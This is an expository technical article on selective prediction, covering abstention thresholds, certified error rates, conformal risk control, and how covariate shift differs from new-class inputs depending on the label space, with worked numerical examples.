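# Covariate Shift and New-Class Inputs: How the Label Space Decides What Selective Prediction Can Promise

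## What does selective prediction promise when nothing shifts?

In selective prediction, a machine learning model may decline to answer. For example, a classifier trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of animal should answer when shown a sharp picture of a horse. If a blurred shape could be a horse or a deer, it may do better to abstain and leave the picture to a person. The problem is to choose which pictures to answer so that the answers are nearly always right and the model doesn't abstain too often. This is harder when the deployed model receives unfamiliar pictures, such as a charcoal drawing of a horse or a picture of an animal outside the ten kinds. The theory starts with the easier case, in which new pictures resemble the training pictures, and most of its vocabulary comes from that case.

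Engineers working on character recognition studied selective prediction as a "reject option" in the 1950s. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) adopted the name selective classification for it.

### Coverage and selective risk

Write $\mathcal{X}$ for the set of possible inputs and $\mathcal{Y}=\{1,\dots,K\}$ for the label space, the set of answers that the classifier can give. The training distribution $P$ generates inputs $x$ together with their correct labels $y$. A selective classifier, in the form that Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use, is a pair $(f,g)$. The classifier $f$ assigns a label from $\mathcal{Y}$ to every input. The selector $g$ assigns 1 or 0, and the pair returns $f(x)$ when $g(x)=1$ and "don't know" when $g(x)=0$. In practice $g$ nearly always compares a confidence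 score $s(x)$ with a threshold $\theta$:

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s(x)\ge\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Raising $\theta$ means abstaining more often. Two quantities describe the result, coverage $\phi$ and selective risk $R$:

$$\phi(f,g)=\mathbb{E}_P[g(x)],\qquad R(f,g)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\phi(f,g)}.$$

Here $\ell$ is a loss, usually the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier answers, and selective risk under the 0/1 loss is the error rate on those inputs.

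Suppose the animal classifier sees 1,000 pictures, answers 800 and gets 16 of those wrong. Its coverage is 800/1,000, or 80%, and its selective risk, the error rate on the pictures it answered, is 16/800, or 2%. The 200 unanswered pictures do not affect this risk, whatever $f$ would have guessed. If $f$ would have got 60 of them wrong, answering everything would have produced 76 errors, a rate of 7.6%. Abstaining therefore reduced the error rate from 7.6% to 2%, but left 200 pictures unanswered, 140 of which $f$ would have labelled correctly.

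Neither number means much alone. A selector that rejects every input never errs, as El-Yaniv and Wiener point out, and it is useless.

### Chow's rule

The oldest way to choose the threshold is to assign a loss to abstaining. C. K. Chow worked out this approach for the 0/1 loss in 1970, and *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) extends it to any loss. In the 0/1 case, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and an abstention has a fixed loss $\varepsilon$.

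Fix an input $x$, and let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability under $P$ that its correct label is $y$. Answering $\hat y$ costs $1-p(\hat y\mid x)$ on average, so the best answer is the most probable label, and its expected cost is

$$r(x)=1-\max_{y\in\mathcal{Y}}p(y\mid x).$$

Abstaining incurs a loss of $\varepsilon$. The overall loss is an average over inputs, and the choice on one input doesn't affect the loss on another, so the best policy minimizes the expected loss on each input separately. It answers when the probability of error $r(x)$ is below $\varepsilon$, abstains when $r(x)$ is above $\varepsilon$, and can do either when they are equal. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the classifier should answer whenever it has more than a 90% chance of being right. With ten labels, the most probable one always has probability at least 1/10, so the best policy never abstains when $\varepsilon>0.9$.

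The same comparison appears in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which proposes tests whose instructions state a confidence target $t$: a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$, or 9 points at $t=0.9$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right is then worth $p-(1-p)\,t/(1-t)$ points on average, which is positive exactly when $p>t$. Answering only when $p>t$ is Chow's rule with $\varepsilon=1-t$. Getting a model to act on the stated target is a separate problem. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier training method whose models did not learn to behave differently at different targets.

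*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule while a language model is still writing out its reasoning. The method stops the attempt once the estimated chance of a correct final answer falls below a reward set for abstaining. On OlympiadBench, a collection of hard mathematics problems, the small model Phi-3 was right 16% of the time when it answered everything. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, it was right on 64% of the rest, compared with 34% for the baseline methods.

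Chow's rule requires the true label probabilities $p(y\mid x)$ under $P$, which nobody knows. With a neural classifier, the largest softmax output is commonly used in place of $\max_y p(y\mid x)$. The network computes a raw score, or logit, $z_j$ for each label $j$ and converts it to $e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. The results are positive and sum to 1, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they match the true probabilities. If the largest softmax output is 0.95 on pictures where $\max_y p(y\mid x)$ is 0.85, a threshold of 0.9 accepts pictures that Chow's rule would refuse.

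*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule stops giving the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes as a remedy. Such errors are common in deep networks. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, say that softmax outputs often approximate the true probabilities poorly. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, prove that the largest softmax output is an optimal score if it equals the probability of a correct answer at every input. That condition is hard for a network to meet, but a selector can work with much less than correct probabilities.

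### Trading coverage against risk

Often nobody can name a sensible $\varepsilon$. Geifman and El-Yaniv invite the reader to imagine setting the cost of disengaging a car's autopilot against the cost of a misclassification. Two other formulations avoid the price by fixing one of the two quantities and optimising the other:

$$\min_{f,g} R(f,g)\ \text{ subject to }\ \phi(f,g)\ge\omega,\qquad\quad \max_{f,g}\phi(f,g)\ \text{ subject to }\ R(f,g)\le\lambda.$$

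The first minimizes risk at a given coverage $\omega$, which suits a clinic that can send only a limited number of slides to a specialist. The second maximizes coverage at a given risk $\lambda$ and suits a clinic that has to limit wrong readings.

Franc and colleagues prove that both problems have solutions of the same form as Chow's: predict the most probable label and put a threshold on $r(x)$, with a random choice, if needed, for inputs exactly at the threshold. The solutions to the three formulations differ only in where the threshold is. This form is plausible because, if a selector accepts a risky input and refuses an equally common safer one, swapping the two lowers the risk without changing the coverage.

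When the target is a selective risk of 2%, the threshold on $r(x)$ generally lies above 2%, because the target limits the average risk over the answered inputs. Most of the 800 answered animal pictures may have almost no chance of error, while the last few admitted have a 15% chance. Meeting the target therefore doesn't guarantee that the chance of error on any particular picture is at most 2%.

The risk-coverage curve plots error rate against coverage for every confidence threshold. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) draws it in the standard way, by sorting the $n$ test predictions by confidence, keeping the most confident fraction $c$, computing the error rate among those kept, and repeating for $c$ from $1/n$ up to 1. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a network on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, and it misclassified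 about 6.5% of test images at full coverage. The error rate fell to 3.8% at 93% coverage and 0.9% at 79% coverage.

Such a curve depends on the score as much as on the classifier. On ImageNet, a far larger benchmark of photographs, the same authors compared the largest softmax output with a score that measures how much the output varies when random parts of the network are switched off. At 60% coverage, 10% of the answered pictures were wrong with the first score and more than 20% with the second. The classifier was the same, and only the order in which it rejected pictures changed. For this reason, Liang and colleagues insist on holding the classifier fixed when comparing scores. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AURC, lower is better), which is convenient but averages over coverage levels that a given user may never choose.

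### A good ranking and a guaranteed error rate

Sorting inputs well and promising an error rate are different achievements, and a method can have either without the other.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how well a selector sorts inputs by comparing it with a perfect ordering, which accepts every input the classifier gets right before any it gets wrong. If the classifier's accuracy on all inputs is $a$, the perfect ordering has accuracy 1 at every coverage $c$ up to $a$, and $a/c$ beyond that. The animal classifier has $a=0.924$, so a perfect ordering would make no errors at 80% coverage, where the actual selector made 16. At 95% coverage, even the perfect ordering reaches an accuracy of only 924/950, or 97.3%. No score can remove all of the shortfall, since some pictures may be inherently ambiguous. Rabanser and Papernot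 bound the rest with terms for a classifier too weak for the task, inputs in the wrong order, sampling noise, and a remainder that includes imperfect training and any change in the data.

At a given coverage, only the order of the scores determines which pictures the selector accepts. Squaring every confidence between 0 and 1, for example, and moving the threshold to match leaves the accepted set unchanged. This is why softmax outputs can be useful scores even when they are poor probabilities, and why recalibration helps less than one might expect. A score is calibrated when, among the answers given with confidence $t$, a fraction $t$ is correct. A correction can achieve this without reordering the scores, and the accepted set at each coverage then stays the same. Conversely, a classifier that gave every picture in the example a confidence of 0.924 would be perfectly calibrated, but its score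 would be useless for choosing among them.

On CIFAR-100, an image-classification benchmark with 100 classes, Rabanser and Papernot tested temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant before the softmax. This can slightly change how inputs rank by confidence, because an input's largest softmax output also depends on its other logits. Temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but barely changed the gap to the perfect ordering. Averaging five separately trained networks, which reorders the inputs, reduced the gap the most.

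A guarantee concerns the number attached to the threshold. Sixteen errors in 800 answers is a measurement on one sample, and a standard 95% interval around it runs from about 1.2% to 3.2%. Choosing the threshold because it looked good on that same sample adds some optimism of its own. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore state the goal as a condition on the procedure that picks the selector from a labelled sample $S_m$ of $m$ examples:

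$$\Pr_{S_m}\{R(f,g)>r^*\}<\delta.$$

The probability is over the draw of the sample. If many teams each drew a fresh sample from $P$ and ran the procedure, fewer than a fraction $\delta$ of them would get a selector whose true selective risk exceeded the target $r^*$. The experiments used $\delta = 0.001$.

Procedures that certify a threshold in this sense remain valid even when the score is poor. If the score is a random number, the selective risk of the animal classifier is 7.6% at any coverage, and a sound procedure will, with high probability, report that it cannot certify 2%, so the user gets no usable threshold. With a perfect ordering but no labelled data, the user knows which picture to answer first but not where to stop. The ranking therefore determines how much coverage is possible at a given error rate, and the labelled sample is needed to certify that rate.

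Under strong assumptions, a selector can guarantee zero error. El-Yaniv and Wiener assume that labels contain no noise and that the true labelling rule belongs to a known finite class. Their selector keeps every rule in the class that fits the training data and answers only where all of those rules agree. The true rule is among them, so an accepted answer cannot be wrong. With high probability, the share of inputs refused shrinks in proportion to $1/m$. This need not hold for infinite classes. With linear classifiers, for example, there are distributions on which any selector that guarantees zero error must refuse every input. The proof of zero error does not use $P$, which affects only how often the selector answers.

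The ordinary promise depends on $P$, because coverage and selective risk are both averages over it. The certificate also assumes that the labelled sample and the deployment inputs are drawn independently from $P$. Liang and colleagues say that most earlier methods address only this setting, and Heng and Soh find the same of most evaluations. If deployment inputs follow another distribution $Q$, the 2% still holds for $P$, but the user now needs the average over $Q$, which a sample from $P$ cannot determine without some assumption linking the two. Chow's rule also relies on every input having its correct label in $\mathcal{Y}$, which is why the probabilities $p(y\mid x)$ sum to 1 over $\mathcal{Y}$. That assumption still holds for the horse in charcoal but fails for an eleventh animal.

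## What separates a covariate shift from an input with no valid label?

The ten-label animal classifier can correctly label the charcoal drawing of a horse, but any label it gives an animal outside its ten classes is wrong. Researchers have defined this difference in several ways. All the definitions classify these two pictures the same way, but they differ on many other inputs, so a guarantee proved under one definition may not hold under another.

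### Definitions of covariate shift and new classes

Write $p$ and $q$ for probabilities under the training distribution $P$ and the deployment distribution $Q$. The usual definition of covariate shift, which Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, also adopt, has two conditions:

$$q(x)\neq p(x),\qquad q(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x).$$

Under covariate shift, some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the label probabilities at each input stay the same. This definition is useful for proofs because whatever a learner finds out about the labels at $x$ under $P$ remains true under $Q$.

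However, it has a gap, because $P$ determines $p(y\mid x)$ only at inputs that can occur in training. Suppose the eleventh animal is a zebra, and zebra pictures never occur under $P$. There are then no training probabilities to compare, so the second condition cannot exclude the zebra, and it counts as a covariate shift. Closing the gap requires the further assumption that a single labelling rule gives every possible input a label in $\mathcal{Y}$. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) make this assumption for two labels in *Beyond Perturbations*. In their setting, a fixed target function assigns 0 or 1 to every input in both training and deployment, so new classes cannot occur.

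Other definitions refer to the set of labels instead. Heng and Soh require that $p(x)$ changes while the support of $p(y)$, the set of labels that can occur, stays the same, as when a model trained on photographs of cats receives paintings of cats. Liang and colleagues require only that the input distribution changes and the true labels are in $\mathcal{Y}$. Both definitions exclude the zebra, but neither requires the labelling rule to stay the same. Goldwasser and colleagues mention image filters that have to follow the law. If the law changes after training, some old answers become wrong, although the possible labels are still "legal" and "illegal". If the mix of images changes as well, this is a covariate shift by the label-set definitions but not by the usual one. Conversely, if the animal classifier moves to a region without deer, the support loses a label, so Heng and Soh's definition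 excludes a case that the usual one admits. Label-set definitions suit people who build benchmarks, since they can check a list of classes far more easily than a set of label probabilities.

The most common name for a shift to new classes is semantic shift. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, model deployment as a mixture in which a share $1-\pi$ of the inputs comes from the training distribution and an unknown share $\pi$ comes from a distribution whose labels all lie outside $\mathcal{Y}$. The classifier need not tell new classes apart, so they all receive one extra label, $K+1$, which never appears in the training data. Yang and colleagues require that the training and test sets share no labels, and *OODBench* (2026) applies the same condition to models that take both images and text. This condition holds only when every test input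 belongs to a new class. If "horse" is a training label and "zebra" is not, a stream of nine horses for every zebra fails the condition, even though a tenth of its inputs have no valid label. For a selective predictor, it is therefore safer to apply the definition to each input separately and ask whether its true label is in $\mathcal{Y}$.

The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) and *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) use a looser formula for semantic shift, $p(y)\neq q(y)$. Doubling the share of horses would satisfy it without adding a class. *COOkeD* (2025) adds that the change must introduce new classes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "semantic shift" to mean a change in the relation between input and label, which is a different problem.

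The term "label shift" needs even more care, because it has at least three meanings:

- Changed class frequencies: $p(y)$ changes while $p(x\mid y)$, the appearance of each class, stays fixed. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) uses the term this way.
- A changed labelling rule, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' example of the law.
- New classes, as in Liang and colleagues' work on selective classification.

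*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) uses "label distribution shift" for both changed label frequencies and unseen classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for both of these and for changed label definitions.

Of the three, only new classes leave an input without a valid answer. Changed class frequencies are not, in general, a covariate shift either. Suppose a blurred shape is equally common among horse pictures and deer pictures, and no other animal produces it. If horses and deer were equally frequent in training, the shape has a 50% chance of being a horse. If there are nine horses for every deer in deployment, the chance is 90%. Under Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 0.2, the classifier should abstain on the shape in the first setting and answer "horse" in the second.

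### New labels do not imply new-looking inputs

Whether the true label is new and whether the input falls in a region that training covered are separate questions. All four combinations occur:

| | True label in $\mathcal{Y}$ | True label not in $\mathcal{Y}$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs overlap with training** | The animal classifier receives the same kinds of photographs, but more of them taken at dusk | A classifier with a label for violins but none for violas receives a viola, with nothing in the picture to show its size |
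| **Inputs do not overlap with training** | A classifier trained only on photographs receives a charcoal drawing of a horse | A cat/dog classifier receives an aeroplane |

Fang and colleagues define overlap as a region where training inputs and new-class inputs both have positive density. They treat the absence of overlap as an extra condition on the problem, because disjoint labels do not guarantee it. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, likewise assume disjoint inputs. Their main setting ignores class labels, and they note that the two sets of inputs may be separate because their labels differ or because their styles differ. A detector guaranteed to flag everything outside the training region would therefore flag the charcoal horse as well as the aeroplane, although a classifier might label the horse correctly.

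If violins and violas are equally common in deployment and their pictures look the same, answering "violin" for those pictures is wrong half the time, and refusing to answer also rejects all the violins among them. A selector that receives only the picture can't avoid this tradeoff, however much training data it has.

The same table shows that researchers define covariate shift differently. Goldwasser and colleagues report that work with guarantees often assumes that $Q$ produces only inputs that $P$ could also have produced. This assumption covers the photographs at dusk but excludes the charcoal horse. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead define covariate shift as a shift to regions disjoint from the training inputs. Two papers can therefore use the term without having any example in common.

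Benchmarks for new classes also often mix new labels with covariate shift. According to *COOkeD*, the "near" test sets differ from the training data only in their labels, whereas the "far" sets also differ in appearance. A method may therefore succeed on a far set by detecting only the change in appearance.

Inputs that look different to a person can have similar features inside a classifier. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A person can easily tell a dog from a cat, but the training task didn't require the network to learn the difference, and its internal features for the two animals overlapped heavily. A score based on distance from the training classes in feature space reached an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen known-class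 input scores higher than a randomly chosen new-class input, so 0.5 is chance.

### The label set decides the case

Goldwasser and colleagues give lung scans as an example of covariate shift. A system trained before 2019 to separate normal from abnormal scans never saw COVID-19 and may miss the new abnormalities, but its label space still includes the correct answer, "abnormal". A hospital could instead use the same training scans to build a classifier that names the disease, with one label for each lung disease known at the time. For that classifier, the same COVID-19 scan is a new-class input, and every label it can give is wrong.

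In a clearer example from Yang and colleagues, a classifier trained on pictures of dogs and vehicles receives a picture of a cat. The cat belongs to a new class if the labels are "dog" and "vehicle", but it is an unfamiliar example of a known class if they are "animal" and "vehicle". The boundary the network learned may separate animals from vehicles as well as it separates dogs from vehicles, so the same training pictures and weights can serve either pair of labels. The picture and the weights alone cannot determine whether the cat has a valid label, because that depends on what the outputs mean to the people using them. If users can edit the list of labels at run time, the answer can change between two queries.

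Such cases are hard to avoid with a thousand classes. Yang and colleagues met many of them while building ImageNet-OOD, a test set of new classes for classifiers trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K. They took candidates from the larger ImageNet-21K, whose categories come from WordNet, a hierarchy of English concepts. They removed every category above or below a known class in the hierarchy because its images might not be new. For example, "frozen dessert" includes ice cream, which is a known class. They also dropped all organisms because the hierarchy doesn't always show where they overlap. It doesn't place cattle under "herbivore", for instance. To deal with cases like the cat, they widened each known class to the most general category that still separated it from the others.

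This left 5,074 candidates, and checking each against all thousand known classes would have taken over five million comparisons. Yang and colleagues compared only categories with the same direct parent, which reduced the work to 13,831 pairs. Human labellers can hardly tell a viola from a violin unless the two are side by side, so some pictures filed under one may show the other. An earlier benchmark had counted "basin" as new, although many of its pictures are indistinguishable from those of the known class "lakeside". "Aqualung" is far from "scuba diver" in WordNet, yet nearly all pictures in both show a diver wearing an aqualung. The same-parent shortcut can miss such pairs because it assumes that distant categories are seldom ambiguous. After 20 hours of manual selection and a six-hour review, 637 classes and 31,807 images remained.

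Less carefully built test sets can contain many inputs mislabelled as new. *ClusterMine* (2025) cites an estimate that the Places benchmark, a common source of supposedly new images, overlaps semantically with ImageNet by almost 60%. On such a set, correctly accepting a familiar object can count as an error because the object is labelled as new.

### Attempts to sharpen or grade the line

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic or Covariate?*, tried to derive the line from the training classes. They represent each class $i$ by its average feature vector $\mu_i$ and define the semantic space as everything that the differences between these averages span:

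$$S=\mathrm{span}\{\mu_1-\mu_2,\dots,\mu_{K-1}-\mu_K\}.$$

The remaining directions form the covariate space, where all classes have the same average. Under simplifying assumptions, including linearly separable classes with Gaussian inputs, a trained linear classifier provably puts zero weight on the covariate directions. If a new class differs from a known one only in those directions, the classifier's outputs for the two have the same distribution, and no method that uses only the outputs can tell them apart.

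They tested the idea with the 126 dog breeds in ImageNet. One network learned 100 breeds as separate classes. Another learned the same 100 breeds as a single class, "dog", alongside 99 other kinds of object. Both then received the 26 remaining breeds. AUROC for telling new breeds from old was 73.2% for the first network and 50.8% for the second, with the largest softmax output as the score. All ten methods they tried on the second network scored between 48% and 53%.

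Long and colleagues present the second result as a flaw in how researchers set up such tests. For selective prediction it is hardly a failure, because a beagle is a dog and a network with the label "dog" should answer. Here the semantic space and the label set give the same result, but they can also give different ones. The network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks has no valid label for a dog. Yet if dogs differ from cats only in directions that weren't needed to tell the training classes apart, this definition would make the dog a covariate shift. The definition is good for predicting which new classes a given classifier can detect, but it doesn't determine whether an answer would be correct.

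*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) bases the distinction on the image alone. It treats coarse, low-frequency content as semantic and fine detail, given the coarse content, as covariate. This is easy to compute, but it ignores the labels, so it must treat a cat image the same way for a dog/vehicle classifier as for an animal/vehicle one, even though only the second has a valid label for it.

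Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose measuring the amount of shift instead of drawing a sharp line between covariate shift and inputs with no valid label. They compare the problem to the sorites paradox, in which nobody can say which grain's removal stops a pile of sand from being a heap. Their examples include near-synonyms ("African bush elephant" and "African elephant"), a category within another ("corn" and "food") and pictures with two subjects (an athlete in a T-shirt). Using CLIP, which maps images and captions into one feature space, they learn a transformation that puts changes of subject in one half of the features and changes of style in the other. In each half, they measure the distance from a test image to its nearest ImageNet-1K image, then use these distances to assign the image one of eight semantic levels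 and one of eight covariate levels.

Such a grid shows how a detector's performance changes with the size of each shift. For most of the detectors tested, AUROC rose by nearly 40 percentage points from the smallest semantic shift to the largest. But selective risk counts each answer as right or wrong, however large the shift. The bush elephant and the viola may both be very close to a known class, but "African elephant" is a reasonable answer for the bush elephant, while "violin" is a wrong answer for the viola.

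More recently, Jaziri and colleagues have tried to identify the type of shift from the input. They prove that a single score cannot do this in general. If different inputs share a score, moving probability among them can produce different shifts from $P$ with the same distribution of scores. Their method, DISC, therefore computes many statistics at successive stages as a diffusion model removes noise from the image. This should distinguish more shifts in practice, but the same argument applies to any list of statistics that gives different inputs the same values. DISC sorts inputs into families, such as a particular corruption or dataset, but whether a family of butterfly pictures has a valid label still depends on $\mathcal{Y}$.

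### Defining "out-of-distribution" by the model's mistakes

A rival view would replace the whole scheme. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, argue that a detector should reject whatever the deployed classifier gets wrong. Each test input with true label $y$, known or new, receives a mark

$$z=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } f(x)=y\\ -1 & \text{if } f(x)\neq y,\end{cases}$$

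and the detector's task is to predict $z$. The zebra always gets $-1$. The charcoal horse gets $+1$ from a classifier that labels it correctly and $-1$ from one that doesn't. A misclassified ordinary photograph also gets $-1$, even though it comes from the training distribution.

The proposal responds to a dispute over whether to accept covariate-shifted inputs. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) counts them as in-distribution, on the grounds that a model should generalize beyond its training data, while other work rejects them all. Averly and Chao recover both policies as special cases. Accepting every shifted input is right for a classifier that makes no mistakes on known classes, and rejecting every one is right for a classifier that is perfect on ordinary inputs and always wrong on shifted ones, but real classifiers fall in between. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection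 From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) also criticizes conventional tests for penalizing a detector when it gives a low score to a known-class image that the model misclassifies, even though rejecting that image is the safe choice.

The model-specific definition is the most convenient one for judging a selector in use because, under the 0/1 loss, the inputs marked $-1$ are the ones that raise selective risk when the selector accepts them, whatever caused the mistake. It is less helpful for proving a guarantee in advance, because the marks depend on a classifier that doesn't exist until training ends. It also doesn't separate mistakes that need different fixes. A misclassified charcoal horse calls for more drawings in the training data, whereas a zebra calls for an eleventh label. Yang and colleagues defend detecting new classes separately in systems that have to keep learning. The definition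 still requires a fixed label space. To mark the dog/vehicle classifier's answer to the cat, someone must first decide whether its output means "dog" or "animal".

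## Does a certified error rate survive each kind of shift?

A certified error rate applies to the distribution that produced the labelled sample. Under covariate shift, a user can often correct it for deployment by giving some labelled examples more weight than others. That correction fails for new classes, because the labelled sample contains no examples of them.

### Certifying a threshold on labelled data

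The procedure of Geifman and El-Yaniv starts with a trained classifier, a confidence score, a target risk $r^*$, a permitted failure probability $\delta$ and $m$ labelled examples held out from training. It searches for the lowest threshold that it can certify:

1. Sort the examples by confidence and take the confidence of the middle one as the threshold $\theta$.
2. Count the $n$ examples with confidence of at least $\theta$ and the $e$ errors among them.
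3. Find the error rate $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{n}{j}b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\frac{\delta}{k},\qquad k=\lceil\log_2 m\rceil.$$

4. If $b<r^*$, try a lower threshold, which accepts more inputs. Otherwise try a higher one. Halve the remaining range each time, for $k$ rounds in all.

The left side of the equation is the probability of seeing at most $e$ errors in $n$ answers when the true error rate is $b$. If the true rate were above $b$, the probability of seeing so few errors would be below $\delta/k$. The search tests $k$ thresholds, so the chance that any bound is too low is at most $k\cdot\delta/k=\delta$.

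The animal classifier made 16 errors in 800 answers, an error rate of 2%. If there is only one threshold to test and $\delta=0.05$, the bound $b$ is about 3.0%, so this sample can't certify 2%. It could do so only if it contained at most nine errors. On CIFAR-10, with about 5,000 labelled images and $\delta=0.001$, Geifman and El-Yaniv set a target error rate of 2% and obtained a bound of 1.99%. The resulting selector answered 84.7% of a separate test set and got 1.5% of those answers wrong.

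The proof assumes each threshold is fixed beforehand, but the search chooses later thresholds based on errors under earlier ones. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) avoids this problem by fixing all candidates before looking at any calibration label. Five scores, 21 thresholds per score and three sample sizes make 315 rules, and each rule gets a failure probability of $0.05/315$. With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% target, the best score let the classifier answer 84.8% of CIFAR-10 test images with 2.05% errors. The error rate was well below the target largely because certifying many rules from a small sample requires a wide safety margin. With 250 images, no threshold could be certified at 5% for two of the five scores.

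The number of labels needed depends mostly on how close the true error rate is to the target. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate it exactly for a target of 10% and a failure probability of 5%. If the true rate is 5%, 179 accepted examples give an 80% chance of getting a certificate. Certifying fifty groups of inputs at once takes 450 examples per group, or 13,407 if the true rate is 9%.

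Step 3 uses the same-distribution assumption. The binomial formula treats the accepted examples as independent draws, each with the same chance of error, and that chance is the selective risk under $P$, not under $Q$.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal methods replace the binomial calculation with a symmetry argument. They assume that the $n$ labelled examples and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the $n+1$ is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) uses the assumption to control the average of any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the threshold rises. The rule picks the smallest threshold that satisfies

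$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\theta)+1\right)\le r^*,$$

where $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$. The added 1 is the worst loss the new input could have. Since the new input is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, its expected loss is then at most $r^*$. This is a weaker promise than Geifman and El-Yaniv's, because the expectation also averages over calibration samples. An unlucky sample can produce a threshold whose risk is above $r^*$, and the theorem doesn't limit how often that happens.

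Selective risk doesn't meet the condition on the loss. If the animal classifier's threshold rises just enough to drop ten correct answers, its error rate goes up from 16/800 to 16/790. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the method to such cases. For selective classification the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and $r^*$ for an abstention. These are the costs in Chow's rule with $\varepsilon=r^*$, but here the average only has to stay below a limit. With coverage $\phi$ and selective risk $R$, the average loss is

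$$\phi R+(1-\phi)\,r^*,$$

which is at most $r^*$ exactly when $R\le r^*$.

The loss can still rise with the threshold, since turning a right answer into an abstention raises it from 0 to $r^*$. Angelopoulos therefore bounds how much the choice of threshold depends on any one example. Let $K$ be the largest number of places in the confidence ordering by which the threshold moves when one example is left out. The expected loss then exceeds $r^*$ by at most

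$$\beta=\frac{2\max(r^*,\,1-r^*)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}.$$

Angelopoulos also states that the excess error rate among answers is at most $\beta$. But abstentions contribute exactly $r^*$ to the loss, so the formula for the average loss only guarantees that the excess is at most $\beta/\phi$. The difference is small when $\beta$ is small and coverage is high. With 1,000 labelled ImageNet pictures and a target accuracy of 90%, resampling gave an estimate of $\beta=0.006$. The uncorrected rule's accuracy was just below 90%, and the corrected rule's was just above. Learn then Test, which limits the probability of failure like Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, was more conservative than both.

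*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) also assumes exchangeability. It gives each new input a number $e\ge0$ constructed so that $\mathbb{E}[L\,e]\le1$, where $L$ is the unknown loss from answering. If the model answers only when $e\ge1/r^*$, and the loss counts as zero when it doesn't answer, the loss is at most $r^*L\,e$, so its expectation is at most $r^*$. This controls wrong answers as a share of all inputs. A further multiple-testing step controls the average loss per answer in a batch.

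### Reweighting under covariate shift

Covariate shift changes how often each input occurs but not the expected loss on it. The weight

$$w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

says how many times more common $x$ is in deployment than in training. It converts an average over $P$ into one over $Q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell g]=\sum_x q(x)\,g(x)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid x]=\sum_x p(x)\,w(x)\,g(x)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid x]=\mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell\,g].$$

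For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. The same step turns coverage under $Q$ into $\mathbb{E}_P[w\,g]$, so the selective risk in deployment is

$$R_Q(f,g)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell\,g]}{\mathbb{E}_P[w\,g]}.$$

Everything on the right-hand side is an average over $P$, so labelled training data can estimate a deployment error rate without any deployment labels if the weights are known.

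Suppose 90% of the pictures the animal classifier answers are taken during the day and 10% at night, with error rates of 1% and 8%. The selective risk is $0.9\times1\%+0.1\times8\%=1.7\%$, which meets a 2% target. The camera then moves to a place where half the answered pictures are taken at night. The error rate on each kind of picture stays the same, but the selective risk rises to 4.5%.

The weights are $0.5/0.9=0.556$ for day and $0.5/0.1=5$ for night. Applied to the old labelled sample, they give

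$$0.9\times0.556\times1\%+0.1\times5\times8\%=4.5\%,$$

the correct rate for the new mix. A weighted certification procedure would then have to raise the threshold to get back to 2%.

The correction makes the estimate noisier. Out of 1,000 labelled answers, only 100 come from night, and they now determine half of the weighted average. The usual summary is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

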